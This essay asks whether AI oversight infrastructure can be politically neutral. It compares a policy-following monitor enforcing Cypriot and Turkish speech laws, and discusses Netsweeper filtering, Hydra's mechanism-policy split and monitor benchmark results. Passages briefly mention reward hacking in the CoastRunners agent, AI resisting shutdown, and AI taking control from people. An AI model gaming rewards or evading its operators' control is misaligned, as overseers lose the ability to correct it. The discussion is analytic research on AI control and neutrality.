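# Whether AI Oversight Infrastructure Can Be Politically Neutral

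## What is claimed, and what neutrality would mean

AI oversight infrastructure is the shared set of technical methods and institutions for making AI systems follow rules and checking that they do. It includes everything from the methods developers use to train a model to the inspectors who examine the finished product. The rule set it enforces may come from a company's written specification, a content code or a law. A common view is that the infrastructure is a neutral tool and that politics enters only with the choice of rules. Critics answer that building the tool already involves political choices. Those who take a middle position accept that full neutrality is impossible but think designers can get closer to it and should try.

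### One monitor, two speech laws

In 2015 Cyprus's parliament voted unanimously to criminalise denial of the massacre of Armenians by Ottoman Turks a century earlier (Associated Press, *Cyprus criminalizes denial of Armenian genocide, other massacres not recognized by courts*, 2015). Turkey denies that the deaths amounted to genocide, and its prosecutors have charged people who write about the subject with denigrating the nation. *Case filed against Tuğçe Yılmaz for "denigrating Turkish nation" dismissed* (Pişkin, 2026) describes one such trial, of a journalist who had interviewed young Armenians about what the title of the journalist's article called a "109-year-long mourning". The prosecutor asked for a conviction, but the court dismissed the case in October 2026 because the time limit for bringing it had run out.

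The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against both kinds of prosecution. In 2011 it found that Turkey had violated the historian Taner Akçam's right to free expression (*Turkish law means history professor lives in constant fear of prosecution*, 2011). In 2015 it held, by ten votes to seven, that Switzerland had been wrong to prosecute a Turkish politician for denying the Armenian genocide (JURIST, *Europe rights court rules against prosecution of Turkish politician*, 2015).

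Suppose Cyprus and Turkey each require every chatbot on the local market to pass its answers through a monitor, and both governments acquire the same one. Such a product already exists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, judges whether the content falls under the policy, and gives its reasoning. The customer writes the policy and can rewrite it at any time without retraining the model. Anyone may download, use and modify the model.

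Cypriot and Turkish officials could use identical software to monitor a chatbot under different rules. The Cypriot rule would block answers that deny the Armenian genocide. The Turkish rule would block answers that denigrate the Turkish nation, and its examples would include the word "genocide". If a user in each country asks what happened to the Armenians in 1915 and the chatbot says it was genocide, the monitor should allow the answer in Cyprus and block it in Turkey. It should do the reverse if the chatbot denies the genocide.

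The monitor appears to favour neither government, since the customers supplied everything that differs between the two outcomes. But OpenAI trained the internal tool on which it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so somebody's sense of where a policy's boundary lies went into the product before any customer saw it. It is also unclear whether the monitor works as well in Turkish as in Greek. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* gives early results for several languages, but they come from ordinary chat and do not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a supplied policy. In both countries, a ministry has also gained a power over chatbots that citizens lack.

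Governments have already used a cruder product on similar terms. Netsweeper, a Canadian company, sells web filters that combine software that intercepts each page request with a database in which the company sorts websites into categories. The customer chooses which categories to block. *Planet Netsweeper* (2018), by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, traced possible installations to 30 countries. The company advertised to schools that its filter complied with American and British guidelines on children's internet use. In the United Arab Emirates, the same product blocked civil rights and HIV-prevention sites under a ready-made category called "Alternative Lifestyles". Citizen Lab concluded that blocking non-pornographic LGBTQ material appeared to be one of the category's principal purposes. After a campaign by rights groups, Netsweeper told VICE that it had dropped the category in December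 2018 (*Netsweeper says it's stopped alternative lifestyles censorship*).

An Emirati customer chose to block those sites, and Netsweeper could say with some justification that it had only supplied the means. OpenGlobalRights' *Identities in the crosshairs* partly conceded this, accepting that a filtering company may be unable to prevent misuse by its customers. It objected to the category, which Netsweeper had created itself and which had little other use. A monitor that lets customers write their own definitions has no such preset categories. It is therefore a better test of whether oversight can be neutral, because it removes the most obvious way for a vendor's politics to enter.

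### The parts of the infrastructure

"Alignment" has two meanings in this debate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses it to mean making AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. Many engineers use it more narrowly, to mean making a system do what its principals (the people or organisations it works for) want. A chatbot that follows the Turkish rule exactly is aligned with the Turkish government in the narrower sense, but it is aligned in Gabriel's sense only if the rule is good.

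"Oversight" is just as loose. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word for policy, governance and review after the event, and uses "control" for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent failures. The neutrality debate needs a broad sense of "oversight infrastructure" that includes both.

- Training on feedback. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the AI system to earn high scores from it.
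- Written specifications. A developer sets down in prose how the system should behave and trains it on the text. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies in this way, under the name "deliberative alignment".
- Monitors. A second system scores an AI's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those above a set threshold. Older monitors learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and never see the policy behind the labels.
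- Capability tests. Evaluators set a model tasks, often before its release, to find out what it could do in the wrong hands, such as break into a computer network.
- Outside audits. People who do not work for the developer examine its models, logs and procedures. As Manheim and Homewood point out, auditing a log for past errors works only if the procedure can establish what happened.
- Technical standards. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on common terms and procedures. They can end up with a good deal of discretion: the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and by Manheim and Homewood's account it leaves standards groups to define what meaningful oversight is.
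- Hardware checks. Devices or records attached to AI chips show where the chips are and how much computing they do, so that an inspector need not take the owner's word for it.

These parts depend on the rule set to very different degrees. Training builds the rules into the model. A monitor like gpt-oss-safeguard receives them as a separate document, and a meter on a chip can count operations without using any rules about what the AI is allowed to say. A finding about one part therefore need not hold for the others.

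### Gabriel's division and the simple thesis

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is building values or principles into an artificial agent so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is deciding which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. This raises the question of who has the right to decide when people hold competing ideas of what is good.

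One of his examples shows why the technical part can look free of politics. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The agent found that it could keep scoring points by going round in circles, and it never finished the race. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Anyone would welcome a solution, whatever their goals, since no government wants a system that pursues a distorted version of its instructions.

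The simple thesis, as Gabriel calls it, holds that researchers can solve the technical problem while leaving the choice of values open, so that "we can 'load' whatever system of principles or values that we like later on". He notes that some who accept it also conclude, usually without saying so, that the philosophical questions can wait.

Gabriel names the thesis in order to question it. He suspects that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximising a numerical reward, suits some moral theories better than others. He keeps the ambition of "value-open design", which engineers would have to pursue deliberately. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, a shorter summary published the same year, Gabriel (2020) adds that the makers of a system that learns from human feedback must still choose whose feedback to use and justify that choice.

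The claim that oversight infrastructure is neutral is broader than the simple thesis, though the two are easy to confuse. The simple thesis is about what researchers could achieve, so it could be true even if every monitor now on sale is biased, provided that someone could build a better one. It also concerns only how values are encoded in AI systems, and so does not extend to auditors, standards committees or the owners of chip registries. Most importantly, the simple thesis could be true and the infrastructure still far from neutral, because a system into which anyone can load any values might take some of them more easily than others, or give great power to whoever loads them.

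### Neutrality of aim, effect and justification

Political philosophers have long argued over whether the state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and in doing so have had to distinguish several meanings of "neutral". Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* defines these meanings for government policies, and the definitions apply to the design of oversight infrastructure with little change.

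A design is neutral in aim if its makers do not intend it to favour any of the contested views or parties, and neutral in effect if it does not help some of them more than others. A monitor whose makers have no opinion about 1915, but which catches forbidden statements more reliably in Greek than in Turkish, is neutral in aim but not in effect. A monitor can also be neutral in effect but not in aim. For example, an official might choose it hoping to hurt the opposition, but it treats all parties alike.

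A design has neutrality of justification when the reasons given for it do not depend on any one of the contested views. A company might tune its monitor to go easy on the governing party on the ground that a calm country is good for everybody. This reason does not depend on any view of the party's merits, but the company's aim plainly favours the party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives a parallel case, in which a state promotes one religion for the sake of civil peace.

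Patten treats a similar example differently. His legislators establish a church without believing its teachings, because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority. He counts both their aim and their justification as neutral, since the church's success is only a means. The disagreement is over whether a means counts as an aim. For oversight systems it should count, because otherwise a vendor could bias a monitor as much as it liked and call the result neutral in aim, as long as it did so for some further purpose.

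Patten's main complaint about these concepts is that neutrality of intention, which covers both aim and justification, is too easy to satisfy, while neutrality of effect is too hard. Even an established church can be neutral in intention. Almost nothing is neutral in effect, because even basic liberties make it harder to sustain unpopular ways of living that would last longer under coercion. This explains much of why people in the AI debate talk past one another. A defender of oversight infrastructure can show that its builders meant no harm to anyone, a critic can show that it helps some people more than others, and both can be right.

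Patten himself proposes "neutrality of treatment", under which the state accommodates rival views equally, whatever the results. He gives the example of a town that opens a public field to softball and cricket players on the same terms, even though it has too few cricketers for a game. A monitor that accepts any customer's policy is like that field.

Any claim about effects also needs a baseline for comparison and a range of people or ways of life to which neutrality applies. Compared with having no monitor, both Cyprus and Turkey gain the power to enforce their laws on chatbots. If the alternative is hiring human censors, most of the gain goes to whichever government has fewer censors. Nobody expects the range to include neutrality between fraudsters and their victims, and Patten also excludes ways of life that would deny other people the freedom to pursue theirs. Neutrality doesn't have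 to be all or nothing, either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which covers political bias in AI systems generally, takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

### Three claims that can be tested separately

The statement that oversight infrastructure is neutral combines three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

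*The infrastructure can be specified without settling contested values.* This claim is mostly about neutrality of justification. One can test it by listing the decisions that builders must make before any rule set arrives and asking whether each could be made without taking a position in a live dispute. Netsweeper's categories fail this test. For a monitor that takes written policies, the decisions to examine include which experts' judgments it learns to match and how it balances missed violations against false alarms.

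*It enforces rival rule sets equally well.* This can be measured by loading opposed rules into the same system and comparing, for each, the share of forbidden items it misses and the share of permitted items it wrongly flags. Suppose chatbots in each country produce 1,000 forbidden answers, and the monitor catches 950 under the Cypriot rule and 700 under the Turkish one. It then misses 50 in Cyprus and 300 in Turkey, so it has served Cyprus better, whatever its makers intended. The comparison should also include cost. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which gives an advantage to a government that can afford the labelling.

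A gap between the two figures would not always be the monitor's fault, though, because denigration of a nation is harder to define than denial of a genocide. According to Pişkin, Yılmaz read out at the Istanbul trial a condolence message from President Erdoğan to the Armenian Patriarchate, and argued that by the prosecutor's reasoning the message could itself be grounds for an investigation. If a rule's limits depend on who is speaking, a monitor given only the words will enforce it badly, and so would a careful human reader given the same information. A fair test has to compare rules of similar clarity, or at least separate errors caused by the rule from errors caused by the system.

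Neutrality can mean that the system *does not favour whoever operates it*. Error rates cannot show this, because a monitor with no errors might strengthen its operator the most. The evidence has to come from institutions and their history: who can obtain the system, who can change its rules, who can inspect its decisions, and what the people subject to it can do in return. Akçam told the European court that fear of prosecution had been enough to make him stop writing about the Armenians. A ministry that can check every chatbot answer in the country needs prosecutions less, and its critics may have no comparable tool. The same monitor could treat Cyprus and Turkey even-handedly and still favour each government over its own dissidents.

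## The case that enforcement can be separated from values

Defenders of neutral infrastructure can accept that a monitor strengthens whichever ministry runs it. They claim that making an AI system follow instructions is a separate problem from choosing the instructions, so a solution to the first would serve anyone with instructions to give. Alignment researchers have argued for this separation in principle, and computer scientists have built systems on a similar plan since about 1970.

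### Trying to do what the operator wants

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the best-known definition of alignment in the narrow sense. He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared A to a human assistant who does their best to do what an employer wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability.

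In Christiano's example, an AI goes to buy apples for its operator because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Knowing the operator better would make it more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI would also try to learn the operator's preferences, and would weigh the risk of guessing wrong against the nuisance of interrupting the operator with a question.

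H can be anyone. A system could be aligned with the Cypriot ministry or the Turkish one, and an engineer could work on alignment without knowing which would be the customer. Christiano said explicitly that working out which action is right is a separate problem, and that an aligned AI might get it wrong, as a person might.

This division helps the defender more than Gabriel's does. Gabriel has people settle on values that engineers then encode, whereas Christiano has engineers build a system that tries to help and finds out what its operator wants, so nobody has to write a full list of values in advance. The phrase "what H wants" is the weak point. Christiano admitted that it was even more problematic than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. People often want incompatible things, so a builder has to decide which of H's wishes the system should heed.

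Christiano first defended the narrow definition by arguing that broader ones include problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. A fellow researcher objected that some of those problems were crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI that sincerely tried to help could still give people power faster than their moral judgement could keep up, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano then conceded that a definition is a bad way to settle which research matters most, but he still wanted to keep the problems separate so that people could work on each one and argue openly about their relative importance. Solving the narrow problem would leave a good deal undone, as the objection shows, but that does not make the narrow problem political.

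In 2022 Christiano also distinguished alignment research from how companies were using it. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to train extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots, and that people who found these frustrating would turn against alignment itself, even though their complaint would be about the rule set. His main concern was more dangerous failures, such as AI systems taking control from people, and he feared that others would judge his work by the wrong standard. For example, his research on detecting anomalies in how a model reaches its answers would look strange if judged as a way to prevent self-driving cars from crashing.

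One critic replied that tools for finding hidden flaws in a model ought to help with both. If so, the case for neutrality gets stronger, because a tool that serves such different purposes is less tied to either.

### The strawberry task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a test of alignment that seems to need no moral theory. The operators ask a very powerful AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else.

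Each part of the request has a purpose. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI has to be highly capable. If it makes strawberries when it could have used its abilities for something else, its operators have managed to direct it. If it then stops, they have also managed to limit it. A liberal and a theocrat could inspect the strawberries under the same microscope and agree on whether the copying had succeeded.

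Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, had earlier isolated a simpler part of the problem, how to convey to an AI that one wants a real strawberry and not a plastic one. At this stage the engineer can set aside philosophical doubts about the word "strawberry" and doesn't have to identify everything humans value. The AI only has to grasp an ordinary concept well enough to do a limited job.

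Some critics find the task unnatural. One pointed out that a truly benevolent AI would probably fail it, because almost two people die every second and the AI would have to stand by while they did. An AI aligned in Gabriel's sense, which does what it ought to do, might abandon the strawberries to save lives, while an AI aligned in Christiano's sense would finish them and stop. The task therefore tests obedience separately from goodness, and defenders of the separation need such a test.

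The harder part is "nothing else", which is impossible if taken literally, because making a strawberry disturbs atoms elsewhere. Defenders read it as a ban on steering the wider world. On this reading, the operators could put the necessary resources in a room, or even a football stadium, and require the AI to have no large direct effect outside. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objects that nobody can say which side effects are too large without drawing on human values.

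Even if that objection fails, the strawberry task is unusually easy to specify. Unlike a ban on denigrating a nation, it has no exceptions or disputed cases. Its defenders also use it as a stand-in for the decisive tasks they would want a powerful AI to perform to make the world safer, which they think it resembles in kind and difficulty. People would disagree much more about those tasks and about who should be allowed to order them.

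### Mechanism and policy in operating systems

An operating system shares a computer among programs and users, and its kernel is the core on which all the other software depends. In *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (1970), Per Brinch Hansen complained that existing operating systems were built on rigid assumptions about how people would use the machine, so they were hard to modify when needs changed. For the RC 4000, a Danish computer, he built a kernel that provided only the basic means of running programs side by side. Other programs, which users could replace, handled choices such as which job to run next.

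A team at Carnegie Mellon University used the idea in Hydra, the kernel of an experimental machine that joined up to 16 minicomputers. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) credited Brinch Hansen with the arguments for separating mechanism from policy, and wrote that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". A mechanism is a means of doing something, such as refusing access to a file, and a policy is a decision about when to use it and on whom.

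Their main example is a researcher who keeps an annotated bibliography on a shared computer and wants colleagues to use it. Colleagues may add entries, but only the researcher should be able to erase the bibliography. Some of the annotations concern the colleagues' own publications, so the researcher also wants to choose who can read them. Most file systems of the time could not enforce these rules. They controlled only whether a person could read or write a whole file, so anyone with permission to read the bibliography could read the annotations too.

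In Hydra, the researcher defines the bibliography as a new type of object with four operations: update, print, print without annotations, and erase. Each user holds "capabilities", which work like unforgeable tickets. A capability identifies one object and has a row of marks showing which operations its holder may apply to it.

Suppose a colleague asks to print the bibliography in full. The kernel checks that the capability is for a bibliography and that the mark for printing is on, and refuses if either check fails. Otherwise, it starts the printing program and gives that program access to the underlying file while it runs. The colleague never gets direct access to the file, so they cannot copy its structure or damage it.

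The researcher can give each person a different set of marks. In the paper's version, one user may do anything to the first bibliography but may only update the second and print it without annotations. Another may only print the second, without annotations. A third has the mark for erasing a bibliography but no access to the erasing program, so the mark is useless.

The kernel compares the marks on the capability with those the operation requires, and it needs no information about what the marks mean. It would make the same comparison whether they governed medical records or a censor's archive. This is probably the defender's purest example of neutral enforcement.

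### Where Hydra fell short

The designers called the separation a compromise in *HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf, Levin and Harbison, 1981). They had wanted ordinary users' programs to decide how to share processor time and memory. But such a program might be faulty or malicious, so the kernel had to prevent it from taking over the machine. Scheduling decisions also come too fast for an outside program to make each one.

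The team therefore put a scheduler in the kernel and let outside programs adjust its settings, such as the priority of each job and how long it could run before giving way. They called this a "parametrized policy". Users still could not replace the basic scheme, in which higher-priority jobs run first and jobs of equal priority take turns.

Roy Levin and four colleagues argued in 1975 that policy decisions remained in the kernel only to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness required. That is a modest exception, but fairness is itself a contested value. Somebody has to choose, for example, between equal shares for every user and equal shares for every job, which would give different results.

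In 1981 the designers still believed that an efficient separation was possible in principle, but they wrote of their own scheduler and the programs that steered it, "we did not achieve it". They had no firm idea how to do better.

The kernel did not dictate who should have access, but it made some policies easier to carry out than others. The team left ownership out of the kernel because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. Without owners, it was very hard to know whom to charge for storing an object. Revoking a permission was also harder than in systems that keep a list of authorised users for each file.

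Still, Hydra did much of what its designers wanted. Several file systems, command languages and schedulers ran on the same kernel at once, and users could write their own. Its history supports the case for partial separation, which is strongest where the system only has to match a request against a permission and weakest where people compete for scarce resources.

### Monitors that take rules as an input

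Like Hydra, a monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard keeps the operator's rule separate from the model that applies it. The model reasons in writing from the rule to a verdict, and the operator's software then decides whether to block the text, send it to a person or do nothing. If a Cypriot official adds an exception for historians who quote denials to refute them, the model can apply the new wording to the next answer.

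Hydra's kernel could compare marks without interpreting them, but a monitor has to interpret the rule it enforces. It must decide whether "the events of 1915" is a euphemism or a neutral phrase, and whether a chatbot that reports the Turkish government's position is endorsing it. The customer writes the policy, but the vendor's training shapes how the model interprets it.

The reasoning model has the same problem with speed that Hydra had. Written reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To save money, the company often runs small, fast classifiers first and applies the reasoning model only to what they flag. An operator that copied this setup would depend on the classifiers as well as on its own written rule. If the classifiers did not flag discussions of the Armenian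 genocide, the Cypriot rule would have no effect on them, however well the official had drafted it.

In March 2026 OpenAI also began to supply some of the rules. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. As with Netsweeper's preset categories, a busy customer may accept the vendor's definitions. But these policies are written instructions that a customer can read and rewrite before using them.

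### How closely verdicts follow the rules

Enforcement can be separated from values only if changing the rules reliably changes the verdicts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was developed from and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool.

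A score of 46.3% can reflect high accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies and independent errors, it would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each. The same model had an F1 score of 82.9% on a public set of moderation examples from 2022. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. These results suggest that the model is useful but still makes frequent mistakes.

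Harder policies expose a bigger problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 conversations in ten fields, including defamation, privacy and discrimination, and pairs each with three policies. The simplest policies contained about 16 rules that could be checked separately. The next level added exceptions and conditions, as laws usually do. The hardest used an invented vocabulary throughout, defined in the policy, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety rules. A model passed only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

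| System | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored highest overall among the models tested. The specialised monitor almost completely failed to apply a policy with exceptions when given the whole document, but did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted. Much of its difficulty was therefore in combining rules, and ordinary software might be able to do some of that.

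The results with invented vocabulary are more troubling for the claim of neutrality. Accuracy fell steeply for every system, even with one rule at a time, which suggests that a monitor works better for customers whose concepts are already familiar to it. Zhang and colleagues also found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when it had denied the claim or attributed it to someone else. Under the Cypriot rule, a monitor with that fault could block an answer explaining why genocide denial is false.

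A monitor with low accuracy may be ignoring its instructions or applying them badly. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested more directly whether monitors follow their instructions. They took conversations that broke a supplied rule and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave the new verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

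DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from about 82% to 74% when the researchers changed the order of the rules, which should have made no difference. So in many cases the specialised model was relying on what it already classified as unsafe, or on a rule's position in the list. The monitor could therefore still block something a customer had deliberately permitted.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) and similar tests now mainly measure this kind of change. *PolicyShiftGuard* pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A Cypriot and Turkish version would give the monitor the same sentence about 1915 under each country's rule. A monitor that always blocked the word "genocide" would score zero, despite being right half the time.

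Newer designs score higher, but on easier tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree that the customer can edit, finds the branch that applies and judges the text under it. It reached 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases and chose the right branch 93.1% of the time. But it only had to classify each case as safe or unsafe, which is much simpler than naming every broken rule. *UniGuard* (2026) gives reason for caution about extending such results to unfamiliar rules. Adding written policies to a small monitor's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test built from similar policies, but barely helped on two other tests.

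A defender can reply that these are ordinary engineering faults and that research is reducing them. Some evidence supports this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer raised its partial-credit score on the hardest policies by 14.5 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, longer reasoning made verdicts depend more on the supplied rules. Today's failures therefore do not refute the simple thesis, but they mean a vendor cannot yet promise customers that the written policy will determine the outcome.

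### Why rivals might share the tools

The practical case for neutral infrastructure starts from rivals' shared interest in keeping control of their AI systems. Cyprus and Turkey disagree about whether the killings of Armenians in 1915 were genocide, but neither wants an AI system that ignores its operators or shuts down a power grid. A government that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to enforce any rules. The two could therefore support the same research on control without resolving that dispute.

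Sharing a tool also helps the rival, so each side has to weigh the benefit against the harm. Suppose Cyprus has a method for keeping AI under control, and that if Turkey adopted it too, the chance of an accident harming both countries would fall from 10% to 4%. If Cyprus would lose 100 units in an accident, sharing the method reduces its expected loss by 6 units. Cyprus should share unless it expects to lose more than 6 units because Turkey's AI is more obedient. In general, sharing is worthwhile when (p − q)L > R, where p and q are the chances of an accident before and after the rival adopts the method, L is the loss from an accident, and R is the harm that the rival's gain would do.

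The condition is easiest to meet for tools that mainly prevent accidents, such as a test of whether an AI will resist being switched off. For a monitor that mainly makes censorship easier, p − q is close to zero and R could be large, so on this argument a rival has little reason to share it. "Oversight infrastructure" includes both kinds of tool, and a good argument for sharing one kind may not apply to the other.

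The size of L matters just as much. Yudkowsky, who expects uncontrolled superhuman AI to kill everyone, would accept almost any R to prevent it. Someone who thinks such a disaster is very unlikely will pay more attention to who gains power in the meantime. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who takes the danger seriously, nonetheless objects that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on how people use it.

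Christiano's fear of a backlash is a domestic version of the same argument. People who disagree about what a chatbot should say about religion or sex may all benefit from research that keeps AI under human control. They are more likely to keep supporting that research if they don't see it as a way to impose one company's norms on everyone.

### Pitt's claim that values lie in users

Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher of technology, has defended neutrality on more general grounds. In a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", Pitt argued that values belong to people, not to technical artefacts. If someone claims that a road bridge embodies a value, Pitt asks them to point to it on the drawings. They can point to the bridge's height, but that is only a number. The engineer may have chosen it for a good or bad reason, but either way the reason belongs to the engineer.

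Pitt also stressed that many people make decisions in producing any artefact. Their values differ, so it would be hard to say whose values the finished object is supposed to contain. On this view, a monitor's threshold is a number, like the height of the bridge, and the values belong to the person who set it and the official who uses it.

The argument usefully corrects loose talk about biased machines by directing attention to people who can be held responsible. But it is less convincing for a trained model than for a bridge. When DynaGuard kept flagging a conversation after the researchers had removed the rule against it, its verdict did not reflect what the current user had asked for. Pitt could trace that verdict to the people who built the model and chose its training examples, but the customer would still have a product that applied those people's judgments instead of the written rule.

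Pitt's thesis is also compatible with a design that systematically favours one side. The values behind Netsweeper's "Alternative Lifestyles" category belonged to the staff who created it and the officials who switched it on, not to the database. But the category still made it much easier for a government to block HIV-prevention sites. Pitt may be right that values belong to people rather than tools, but whether a design is neutral in its effects depends on what it makes easy and for whom.

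## The case that technical systems carry politics

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), published more than thirty years before Pitt's essay, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the height of a bridge can help determine who has power over whom. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and accepted that steel and transistors have no opinions. He argued that a technical system can create or support such an arrangement before anyone decides how to use the system, so a critic who asks only whether people use a tool well or badly will miss the arrangement.

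### Two ways for a technology to be political

In Winner's first kind of case, the design of a device settles a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders at a Chicago factory that made reaping machines. The factory spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. McCormick wanted the machines to "weed out the bad element among the men". They made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, but by then the union was gone.

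Technologies of this kind are flexible enough that a similar device could have had quite different results, so their features matter as well as the decision to adopt them. Winner cites the historian David Noble, who compared two systems for automating machine tools. The systems had similar basic components, but the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor.

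In the second kind of case, a technology requires a particular form of authority, or strongly suits it, however people arrange the details, so the only important decision is whether to have the technology at all. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which any state that owns one, democratic or not, has to keep under a strict chain of command. In 1872, Friedrich Engels made a broader claim of this type against anarchists who hoped to abolish authority. He argued that even if workers owned the cotton mill, they would still have to keep the hours that the steam engine required.

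Engels thought that the mill required obedience. Advocates of solar power claimed only that solar panels suit self-governing communities, because local people can understand and run them. Winner also separates authority inside a technical system, such as factory discipline, from the system's effects on the society outside. For example, a navy can be strictly hierarchical in a country that elects its government.

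### Which kind centralised AI oversight would be

Suppose a single public body ran a monitor that every chatbot had to use, and also kept a registry of all advanced AI chips. The monitor would be flexible in Winner's sense. A ministry could run gpt-oss-safeguard on every chatbot in the country, and a newspaper could run it on the ministry's chatbot. The software works equally well under either arrangement, so centralising it would be a political choice that the engineering does not require.

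The registry is closer to the bomb, because somebody must have the power to compel owners to register. It exists to show that nobody has secretly assembled a large stock of computing power, and it can't show that if owners may decline. Rival governments could divide the power to compel registration, or inspect each other's records, but registration would still have to be mandatory.

People will accept more compulsion when the danger is greater. Winner discusses a proposal to fuel nuclear reactors with recycled plutonium, which terrorists might steal. The legal scholar Russell Ayres warned in 1975 that the risk of theft would create pressure for a powerful central authority with fewer checks from courts and legislatures. Winner expected background checks, wiretapping and informers, which officials could justify as necessary to keep the plutonium safe. The same reasoning would apply to AI if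 one stolen model could help somebody kill millions of people. If an unsupervised model could do nothing worse than commit fraud, many separate overseers would be enough, even with a few gaps between them.

Whether AI oversight has to be centralised depends partly on how much harm a single system could do, which is disputed. People who expect a catastrophe will see central authority as a practical necessity, while those who don't will see it as a power grab. The need may also vary between systems. Winner accepted that a ship at sea might need a captain and an obedient crew, but pointed out that a ship in dock needs only a caretaker. Similarly, strict control could be justified for the few most dangerous models without being justified for every chatbot.

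Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, report a related argument by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI favours centralised government because it needs large amounts of data and computing power. They also cite a contrary view. Harari's argument is about AI itself, so it would apply even if nobody oversaw AI. If he is right, an overseer might add to this centralisation or be the only institution strong enough to limit it.

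Winner was wary of appeals to necessity in general. The business historian Alfred Chandler had shown that railways needed large managerial hierarchies to run safely. Winner thought the evidence for this was strong, but noted that car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia had tried other arrangements. He worried most that such arguments end discussion. Anyone who objects in the name of liberty or equality is told that this is "no way to run a railroad", and the objection is dismissed.

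### The tomato harvester

McCormick's machines were political because McCormick meant them to be. Winner's best evidence that a machine can be political without anyone intending it is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s on. Crews of farm workers used to go through a field three or four times, picking the ripe tomatoes and leaving the rest to grow. The harvester cut down the plants and shook off the fruit in a single pass. The shaking would have damaged ordinary tomatoes, so researchers also bred harder ones, which had less taste.

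The mechanical tomato harvester lowered costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000. If the saving leaves out the purchase price, a grower had to harvest between 7,000 and 10,000 tons to recover that price, which only a large farm could do. The number of tomato growers in California fell 85%, from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Production rose substantially over the same period, so average output per grower must have increased more than sixfold. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

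William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, explicitly cleared the inventors of any wish to concentrate the industry. The harvester was therefore not designed to favor either large or small farms, but its effects were very far from neutral. Winner cites the later addition of electronic sorters as one design change that altered how the harvester shifted wealth and power in California farming.

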